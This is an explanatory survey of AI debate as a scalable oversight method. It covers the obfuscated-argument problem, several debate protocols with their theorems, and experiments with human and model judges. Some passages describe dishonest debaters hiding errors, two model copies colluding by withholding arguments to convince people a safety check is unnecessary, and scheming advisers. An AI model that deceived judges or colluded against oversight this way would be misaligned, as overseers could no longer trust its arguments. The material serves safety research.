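Some long arguments are safer because their conclusions hold unless many steps fail. If a false conclusion requires at least 10 wrong steps out of 100, the judge has about a 90% chance of finding one by checking 20 steps at random. If it requires only one wrong step, her chance can be as low as 20%. Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol builds on a similar idea and requires honest debaters to have arguments that small errors cannot overturn.

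### What one checked step can justify

A judge who approves a whole chain of reasoning after checking one step relies on the opponent to have checked the rest. Barnes told Filan that a judge can read a debate transcript without learning why the answer is correct. The judge can conclude only that if every unchallenged claim is correct, the answer is too. The opponent's silence about those claims is evidence only if the opponent would have found any mistake in them, just as a clean code review is informative only if the reviewer would have noticed a bug.

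Narrowing a disagreement to one step is reasonable when the advisers can check everything that the judge skips. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol in which one adviser writes out every step of its reasoning and the other points to a wrong one. If people can judge each step, the human judge needs to check only one, while the opponent reads the rest. But a model may have learned shortcuts from a huge amount of text, and the version of its reasoning that people can follow may be too long for either adviser to write out.

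Splitting the reasoning recursively was supposed to solve this, because the advisers would expand only the disputed part. It fails if exactly one answer in the chain is wrong and neither adviser knows which, since the opponent then has to check them all. Barnes and Christiano came to the same conclusion. They think that when the advisers have limited computing power, the judge can trust roughly the arguments that the advisers could have written out in full and checked. Debate can still save her a lot of reading in those cases, but she gains far less than one might expect from the PSPACE comparison.

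The limit also affects amplification. A person may split a question into parts that her copies of the model cannot answer reliably, and the result can look just like that of a good split.

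## Debate rules that penalize fragile arguments

In the debates of the last section, a liar could win by hiding one mistake among a hundred steps, because neither debater could find it. Since 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and several collaborators have designed three sets of rules to prevent this. In each, one AI debater, Alice, defends an answer, another, Bob, challenges her, and a person settles one small question at the end. Under the 2023 rules, Alice has to write out her whole argument. The later rules let her expand only part of it, but penalize her if a single hidden mistake could overturn her conclusion.

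### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with arguments that a person could check in full given unlimited time. Alice writes out every step. Bob reads them all and either accepts the argument or points to one step he considers wrong. The person judges only that step, and her verdict decides the debate.

Their motivating example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Reading a whole contract to grade one training example would be far too expensive. Under these rules, a person would read the same small number of sentences no matter how long the contract was.

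In a "doubly efficient" debate, the person does much less work than checking the whole argument, and the honest debater does little more than solve the problem. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Bob can always find a wrong step because he can see every step and, the theory assumes, can predict how a person would judge each one.

People often disagree about a step, so a second version of the rules uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must leave out any with clear methodological flaws. For one study, she estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would see such a flaw. If Bob objects, the developers ask human raters, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see one.

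Small errors in these estimates could add up over thousands of steps. The guarantee therefore applies only if a small shift in people's verdicts shifts the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times as much. The number of ratings then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. It can still be huge, since the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step when *K* is 1. Proofs like this are rarely optimized for small numbers, so a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

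Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the method as a kind of process supervision, in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, compete to convince a person that an answer came from reasoning she would endorse. After training, nobody judges the debates, and users trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object.

The drawback is that Alice must produce the complete argument. For a large program, that would mean documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible objection in advance.

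### How little the judge has to read

When Bob can find the mistake, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and transcript together, to decide every debate about a problem correctly.

Suppose a computation has *s* elementary operations, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob then gives the index of an operation whose result is wrong, which takes log₂ *s* bits. The judge reads that index, looks up Alice's result for the operation and its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows. In total, the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

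The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, she must read at least log₂ *n* bits of the question and transcript combined, or about 20 for a question a million bits long. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three bits. The main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n* can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of the class PSPACE from the last section. So if efficient debates can settle a problem, they can settle it with a judge who reads very little.

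Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is. That is the minimum, and the number they prove is enough grows slowly with the size of the computation. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Most of what the judge reads is Bob's directions to the mistake, which Bob can't give if he can't find it. They leave open whether the counts stay low for debaters with limited computing power.

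### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job from finding the mistake to estimating how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that her answer is right. She receives an opening bonus that is larger, on average, the higher his probability is.
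2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits her claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the claim. If it has moved in the direction Alice named, she gains the size of the move, and if it has moved the other way, she loses it.
4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
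5. A person judges the last sub-claim. Alice gains or loses the gap between Bob's probability and the person's verdict in the same way.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise with each round.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the conclusion a 0% chance of being right and each step a 99% chance, and he says exactly one step is wrong. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 3 of the debate. She picks a step of her argument at random and says that 99% is too low. In 99 of 100 cases, the person finds the step correct and Alice gains 0.01. In the other, she loses 0.99. On average she gains nothing, whereas under the older rules she would have won 99 of those 100 debates.

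But Bob could make the same estimates if all 100 steps were correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring *stability*. A way of splitting a claim into sub-claims is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the answer to each sub-claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong. For a proof with 100 necessary steps, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 100% chance that the proof fails. For a majority vote among studies, two thirds of which support a drug, *ρ* is only 4.

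The rules fix a value of *ρ* in advance. With *ρ* set to 4 and a single round of splitting, the opening bonus is at most 1/16 of a point, or about 0.06. Against the correct 100-step proof, Bob can withhold that bonus by denying the conclusion, and he loses only 0.01 when the person confirms a step, so he benefits from lying. If instead 66 of 99 papers support Alice's conclusion, Bob can deny it consistently only by maintaining that at least 17 of the 66 don't. His probabilities for the 66 papers must then be too low by at least 17/66, or 0.26, on average. Alice picks the paper where his estimate is worst and gains at least 0.26, which is more than the bonus Bob withheld.

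If Alice knows the answer to every sub-claim and has a stable way to split the question, she can earn the full bonus by being truthful, whatever Bob does. If she often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below the full bonus, even if her arguments are unstable. Stability therefore matters for usefulness but not for safety. When Alice can find only unstable arguments, she does not earn the full bonus, even if both debaters know she is right.

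The main theorem behind the guarantee was wrong in an earlier version of the paper because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected theorem.

The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to train Bob. It constructs him by adjusting his estimates until Alice can't distinguish them from the truth, which requires knowing the true answers. This shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find him. His size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about a billion for 10 sub-claims and has 90 digits for 99.

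### Choosing a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers yes or no to each. When her answers are combined by a rule agreed beforehand, such as majority vote, the result must match her claim. Bob then calculates how easily errors in her answers could overturn the conclusion. If they could do so too easily, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the combining rule, and they repeat the process for that sub-claim. At the bottom, a person judges one sub-claim, and Alice loses if she answered it wrongly.

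In the main example, Alice has done a social science project and claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. Each sub-claim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support it. If her claim is false, fewer than half do, which is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the probability that it is false is at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1/4. He can ignore the papers that she says don't support the assumption, since lying about those would only hurt her case.

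Suppose the debate has three levels, with 99 sub-claims at each split. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. A single debate takes one judgment and exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. One debate is weak evidence, since a lying Alice could win as many as 63 out of 64. After 191 debates, the chance of having exposed the false claim is 95%.

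If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, one wrongly counted paper would overturn it. Bob's random pick would find that paper only 1 time in 50, or 1 time in 125,000 over three levels. The table shows how quickly Bob's chance improves as she claims more support.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | How many must be false if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking a false one | Sensitivity *ρ* |
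|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

If the rules allow a sensitivity of at most 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers. With 50 she loses immediately, even if all 50 are sound and her claim is true. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural. An argument that depends on the exact verdict about each of 50 papers is suspect when the verdicts are matters of human judgment.

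In this example Bob needs only arithmetic and random numbers, not knowledge of which papers are bad, so a simple program could take his place. Under the older rules, the person had to trust that Bob would have found any mistake. Here she depends on her own verdict, the random draw, and the rule for combining the answers. Li and colleagues require that people can easily confirm that the sub-claims would settle the claim.

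### Fractional block sensitivity

The sensitivity in the table is *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from theoretical computer science. A set of Alice's answers is a *sensitive block* if changing all of them, and leaving her other answers as they are, would change the conclusion. In the example with 66 papers, any 17 papers form a sensitive block. In a 100-step proof, each step is a sensitive block by itself. Loosely, fractional block sensitivity counts the separate ways to overturn the conclusion, with overlapping blocks counted as fractions.

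Formally, it is the solution of a linear program, a problem in which one maximizes or minimizes a sum under linear constraints. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) ≥ 0, and

maximize ∑ *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks, subject to ∑ *w*(*B*) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain answer *i*, for every *i*.

For the proof, each step is its own block and can have weight 1, so the sum is 100. For the 66 papers, one can spread the weight evenly over all groups of 17. Each paper is in 17/66 of the groups, so the total can reach 66/17, or about 3.9, before any paper exceeds its limit.

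Every such program has a *dual*, which always has the same solution. It puts weights on the answers instead of the blocks. Give each answer *i* a weight *t*(*i*) ≥ 0, and

minimize ∑ *t*(*i*) over all answers, subject to ∑ *t*(*i*) ≥ 1 over the answers in *B*, for every sensitive block *B*.

Bob uses the dual to choose a sub-claim, picking *i* with probability *t*(*i*) divided by the sum of all the weights. That sum is at most *ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so those answers form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*. With 66 papers, each has weight 1/17 and Bob is equally likely to pick any of them. Under another combining rule, some sub-claims might matter more, and he would pick those more often.

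In prover-estimator debate, a split is *ρ*-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most *ρ*.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single AI system instead of two debaters. In one of its protocols, the system can prove its result to a much weaker checker if changing a small fraction of the human judgments involved could not alter the outcome. Li and colleagues show that this condition is a special case of bounded sensitivity for a single split. The protocol needs the whole computation laid out in advance, whereas Alice can split her claims as the debate proceeds.

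### Guarantees that do and don't depend on the opponent

The two later protocols give different guarantees about honesty. In prover-estimator debate, for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can hold her payoff down, but a different Alice might require a different Bob. This is a *Stackelberg* guarantee, named after an economic model in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. Developers would have to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he had a good response to her latest strategy. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions.

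Under the rules of Li and colleagues, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate, and Bob can use the same strategy against any opponent. The guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable. Neither their paper nor the earlier one includes experiments with language models, so this remains a prediction.

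### Why other rules could not do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for arguments with *d* levels in which every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*. Even if the person and an honest Bob act as one checker that sees Alice's entire argument and can question her freely, the checker must look up at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d* human judgments to be right with probability 1 − *ε*. With *ρ* = 4, three levels and a 5% chance of error, that is 58 judgments, compared with the 191 debates calculated above. Other rules might therefore reduce the number of judgments by a constant factor, but it would still grow as *ρ*^*d*.

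The count includes judgments that Bob predicts himself. Doubly-efficient debate asks a person only one question, which works only because Bob has checked every step.

The proof changes the human judgments in places where the checker is unlikely to look. If the argument is fragile, a few changes are enough to reverse the conclusion, and the checker will probably see the same judgments as before. The proof requires the bottom-level questions to differ from one another, because otherwise checking one would settle many of them.

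It also treats human judgment as a *black box*: the debaters and the checker can look up a person's answer to a question but cannot examine how she reaches it. Classical theorems about interactive proofs are much more powerful, but they require access to the code of the computation being checked. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment. They conclude that better debate protocols would need some other way to relax the black-box assumption.

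### Sound arguments that are fragile

Most mathematical proofs fail the stability test, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. Alice needs only one stable argument for a claim, but for many theorems she may not have one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in the paper on prover-estimator debate that future rules could require Alice to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, with debate used for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

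Some practical claims fit neither category. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that Alice could defend code she wrote with many tests, so that her case would survive Bob's doubts about any one of them. But the function that was supposed to open only files inside `/safedir` would have passed hundreds of ordinary tests, and an unusual folder name still got around its check. "Most tests pass" is a stable argument, but it doesn't establish that the code is secure. The claim that no input gets around the check would establish that, but it is as fragile as a proof.

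### When the person is wrong about a sub-claim

All the guarantees assume that the person judges the last sub-claim correctly or, in the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate, that people's verdicts are right on average. Even modest errors make random sampling much less efficient. Suppose that in the three-level example the person recognizes every false sub-claim but also wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, independently each time. Over 191 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 10, and a liar who kept her false answers to a minimum would lose about 12. The person could no longer reject a claim after one loss, and would need about 2,600 debates to tell the two apart with 95% reliability.

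If the human judge always gets a question wrong, the result will be wrong however often Bob picks it, so Alice has an incentive to build her arguments on such questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

### Debaters that have to learn what convinces the judge

The theory behind these rules mostly treats an AI system's advantage as computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the advantage is more likely to consist of facts about the world that people haven't learned. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If it seems to solve problems that are intractable in general, that is probably because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. This matters for debate because learned knowledge may not split into sub-claims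 that a person can judge. For example, an AI system doing engineering work may have learned from thousands of cases that a certain kind of bolt tends to crack.

Lechner and colleagues also object that earlier theory assumes debaters who already know how the judge will rule. In training, debaters have to learn this from one verdict at a time, and nobody tells them the true answers. In one simple example, Alice repeatedly faces the same question and chooses an answer and one of two arguments for it. One argument settles the matter correctly, and the other makes the verdict depend on Bob's reply. If Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and Bob happens to give replies that let her win, she has no reason to change and stays wrong forever. Bob's training doesn't prevent this if it considers only his worst-case losses, because in the worst case he loses every round whatever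 he does. In this example, counting only the losses he could have avoided solves the problem and limits Alice's expected mistakes to at most 1.5.

That fix isn't always enough. In another constructed example, opposing debaters can be wrong on half the questions even with this better objective, while debaters who cooperate to find the answer make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. However, they assume that cooperating debaters pursue correct answers, which is the behavior debate is supposed to produce in models that may not have it yet.

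Their result about wrong verdicts also applies to cooperating debaters. Suppose that with a perfect judge, the best debaters would make *d* mistakes before learning the right answers. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *k* × *d* for some classes of problems. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. A judge who is wrong in a small share of debates could therefore train a model that is wrong much more often than she is.

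## Human judges with two opposed advisers or a single one

The guarantees for debate assume a person who judges the last sub-claim correctly. Since 2022, researchers have also measured how often real people judge correctly. In most of these experiments, the judge reads a few rounds of argument about a whole question, from two opposed advisers or from one, and picks an answer instead of judging a single disputed step.

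### What each arrangement asks of the advisers

A judge with one adviser needs evidence that it is honest, and she must be able to verify that evidence herself. A good track record could provide it. If a pharmacist has confirmed an adviser's answers to 200 questions about drug interactions, the judge can reasonably believe its next answer on that subject. But the record covers only questions of that kind, and it is weak evidence if the adviser can tell which answers nobody will check.

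Two opposed advisers don't have to be honest by nature, but they must be about equally good at arguing and must not cooperate against the judge. True answers must also be easier to defend than false ones.

Debaters that are copies of the same model are equally capable, but one can still have an advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier experiments had found that judges may favor whoever speaks second. They also instructed each debater to keep to its assigned line of reasoning, because developers train models to be truthful and the two might otherwise drift toward the same position in different words. A debater's reluctance to lie also distorts the experiments by making the truth look easier to defend than it would be against a debater that lies readily.

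Collusion is harder to rule out. Suppose two copies of a model share the goal of convincing people that a certain safety check is unnecessary. Whenever the question comes up, the copy assigned to defend the check leaves out its best argument and loses. Each copy defends the check half the time, so over many debates neither scores lower than if both had argued as hard as they could. The zero-sum score gives each copy a reason to break the arrangement, since it would win more debates that way, and training on each debate separately should reinforce that, but only until training ends.

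If the debaters colluded by withholding arguments, the judge could not tell, because a withheld argument looks the same to her as one that doesn't exist. Developers could look for collusion by running debates on questions whose answers they know and checking whether the correct answer loses unusually often on some subjects. This works only if the debaters can't tell those questions from the others. In the human experiments so far, the debaters argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, so the results are weak evidence about models that tend to cooperate with each other.

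Whether truth is easier to defend depends on the judge and the subject, and this is what the experiments mostly measure.

### Stories the judge cannot read

The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates on QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates did not make judges more accurate.

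*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same set of questions but hid the text from the judges. The advisers, most of them from New York University's student debate team, had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Each judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the story and saw only the passages the advisers quoted, which were certified as genuine.

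Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the right or the wrong answer with equal probability. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. Accuracy varied a good deal among judges, and each judge in the better half was right in at least 90% of human debates. When judges were at least 95% confident after a debate, they were still wrong 12% of the time.

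When the advisers were AI models instead of people, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. The models quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. They were also much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer, so a single AI adviser was less likely than a human one to mislead the judge.

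A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI advisers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters were versions of GPT-4 Turbo that drafted 16 arguments for each turn and submitted the strongest. Human judges were right 88% of the time. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% in tests without a debate, as Quanta Magazine reported. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as a lone adviser became more persuasive. Julian Michael cautions in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge in the single-adviser tests was far too easy to exploit, since it believed the adviser about 90% of the time.

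Debate works well when the advisers can quote from a text that the judge cannot see. Suppose she must decide why a captain turned his ship around. The dishonest adviser quotes him telling the crew that they are short of fuel. The honest adviser quotes a later page, where the captain admits to the ship's doctor that the tanks were full. The judge needs to read only two sentences to know the answer. With the dishonest adviser alone, she would have seen the first quote and had no way of knowing about the second.

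The judge lacked a fact, and her other adviser supplied it in a quote that she could trust without trusting the adviser. A judge who lacks understanding is worse off. For example, someone who knows no metallurgy could read every page of a report on a bolt and still not know whether the bolt will crack. Hiding the story also makes the unaided baseline very low, because a judge who has not seen it can only guess, so almost any information from it will help.

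Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate using weaker models as stand-ins for human judges. In some tasks, the advisers had a text the judge lacked. In others, which covered mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, the judge saw everything the advisers saw but was less capable. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It also beat the judge answering alone when the advisers had the hidden text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, though the gain was smaller than in earlier studies.

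### Judges who already have an opinion

People usually have some opinion about an important question before they judge it, whereas they have none about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, on which many people had firm views. From about 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with skeptical ones.

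The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. A judge first said whether she thought a claim was true and how confident she was. She then questioned one or two advisers over three rounds and answered again. The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to relevant sources they could cite. The researchers analyzed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Each took about 11 minutes.

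| Judges | Debate, before → after | One adviser, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both people with mainstream beliefs and skeptics by about seven points. A single adviser made the mainstream group worse and skeptics somewhat better, and for skeptics the difference between debate and a single adviser could be chance. The researchers added claims about climate change for the published version, and debate was ahead there too, but by less. They report an advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

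What a single adviser does to a judge depends on whether it is right. Rahman and colleagues broke the consultancies down by whether the adviser was right and whether the judge had agreed with it at the start:

| Adviser's position | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge agreed | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Right, and the judge disagreed | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
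| Wrong, and the judge agreed | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
| Wrong, and the judge disagreed | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a wrong adviser argued against them. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, 60% did. Across all rows, judges were right 84% of the time with a right adviser and 37% with a wrong one. They ended on the adviser's side in 73% of all sessions and were not very good at telling when the adviser was right.

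Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, the sessions with one adviser. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always reporting 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancies.

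A judge in these debates could notice when an adviser contradicted itself or ignored an objection. But she mostly had to take an adviser's word about what the cited studies had found, or rely on the other adviser to object. The seven-point gain may therefore come partly from better judgment and partly from a warning that the first account was disputed.

As a judge, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. It was right 78.5% of the time, more often than people, when the researchers had it imitate a real participant and gave both it and the debaters that person's age, politics and pandemic beliefs. But it reached the same verdict as the participant it imitated in only about two thirds of debates.

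### Subjects that few people know

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online to judge statements on subjects most of them knew little about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. The topics included supersonic aircraft and mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Someone with the false belief that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research and not an existing market.

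Each person judged only one question, so no earlier debate could influence their answer. Each adviser was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and had three turns of up to 100 words. The advisers had no text that the judge lacked, but they had more general knowledge and skill.

Debate between two opposed advisers raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. To test whether people had learned about the wider topic, the researchers asked another group about a related statement that the debate had not covered. This group's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

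The 16-point rise is the study's most quoted result, but the final score of 57.6% matters as much. Judges in the debate group began below the 50% expected from random guessing, so a debate that only made them doubt their first answer and guess again would have raised them to 50%, which would account for more than half of the gain. Based on the published percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the single-adviser group about 80. With groups this small, neither the 8 points above chance nor the 9 points between the two groups' final scores is clearly distinguishable from luck. The best reason to believe the result is that it is consistent with the other studies.

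Training on these verdicts would reward the false side in more than 40% of debates. Keeping only confident verdicts would reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Among all judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. Among those who gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but only about a quarter of verdicts were that confident. Discarding the rest would follow Bowman's advice that judges should leave a debate open when neither side has settled it.

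Models gained less than people did as judges, and some became less accurate. Most already had the facts before the debate. Debate lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, although a single adviser lowered it by about as much. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

The researchers also told models to hold a correct or a false general belief, to make them resemble the human judges. On average, Sonnet 4's accuracy then barely changed, but the accuracy of models given the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions asked the model to take a perspective and also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so its answers may reflect instruction-following more than persuasion by the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when the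 judge is moderately weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. They did not vary that gap in ability directly, and newer models would have to be tested again.

### Panels of judges

If each judge is right slightly more than half the time, a group might do better. Carro and colleagues tried several ways to combine people's judgments.

| Arrangement | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
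|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| People discussing in small groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person discussing with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote without discussion | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The weighted vote was the most accurate, and the gain from debate was statistically significant for both kinds of voting. People gained nothing from talking to one another after the debate. The researchers formed the voting panels from verdicts they had already collected. The results are promising, but nobody has yet tested the method with panels set up in advance.

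The benefit is roughly what one would expect from probability. If three people are each right 61% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 66% of the time. Getting to 95% with such judges would take dozens of people per question even if their mistakes were independent, and people who share a misconception about mirror life would not make independent mistakes.

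Increasing a panel from three to seven model judges did not significantly improve accuracy under any rule. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. After a debate, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. Those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong (25.8% compared with 17.7% in panels of three without forced consensus). Discussion helped only in panels of seven that combined models from different companies and gave them different personal backgrounds, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The study did not separate the effect of the different models from that of the different backgrounds.

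### An adviser that is wrong half the time

Nearly all of these studies compare debate with a single adviser that argues for the false answer half the time. Michael explains in his talk that this adviser represents ordinary training on human approval, in which a person rates what one model tells her. But a real assistant is usually right much more than half the time. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that if debate beats this baseline, it shows little more than that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

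The COVID-19 study allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Judges there were right 84% of the time with a right adviser and 37% of the time with a wrong one. If they had reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right more often, their accuracy would have been:

| How often the adviser is right | Judge with one adviser | Judge who always defers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
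| 90% | 79% | 90% |
| 99% | 83% | 99% |

In the same study, judges were right 70% of the time with debate. An adviser that is right more than about 70% of the time would therefore have served them better than a debate. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, they would have done better still by simply believing it. Judges might trust an adviser more once they knew its record, which would raise the figures in the middle column further.

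Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the last column to argue against evaluating oversight by accuracy at all. In their imagined protocol, OpenTrust, a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would be more accurate than any protocol that relied on a weak judge's decisions. But it would provide no oversight, because the judge would also believe a model that decided to lie.

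### Letting the adviser choose its answer

In open consultancy, the single adviser chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that this can work even if the adviser may be *scheming* (pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own aims), as long as developers train it to produce answers and justifications that are as convincing as possible.

Suppose a judge would believe a good argument for the true answer 90% of the time and a good argument for the false one 70% of the time. If the adviser argues for a random side, she usually believes it whichever side that is, and she is right only 60% of the time. If the adviser is instead rewarded for convincing her and picks the side most likely to do so, it will choose the true answer, and she will be right 90% of the time. A scheming adviser that preferred the false answer would get less reward for defending it. The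 judge is no better at evaluating arguments in the second case, but the adviser's choice of side is now evidence about which answer is true. If the false answer were the more convincing one, that choice would always point her to the wrong answer.

Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 debate study, objected that a single adviser gives a judge nothing to compare. He said he could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge might accept either one alone, but would have to choose between them after seeing both. The reply was that debate will probably work better for very capable systems, because it often matters how arguments answer each other, but nobody knows for which tasks this starts to matter.

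Kenton and colleagues compared the two setups using models. When advisers could choose which answer to argue for, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate, with two opposed advisers, than in consultancy, with one. In an online discussion of the study, the researchers explained that they scored the judge's answer rather than the adviser's because the judge's answer determines the feedback the adviser would receive in training. The adviser's own accuracy would be more useful to a user who only wants the right answer today.

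### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better an adviser does by telling the truth. Let *p*⊤ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an adviser has argued for it, and *p*⊥ the probability that she gives to the false answer after an adviser has argued for that. The *agent score difference* is

log *p*⊤ − log *p*⊥.

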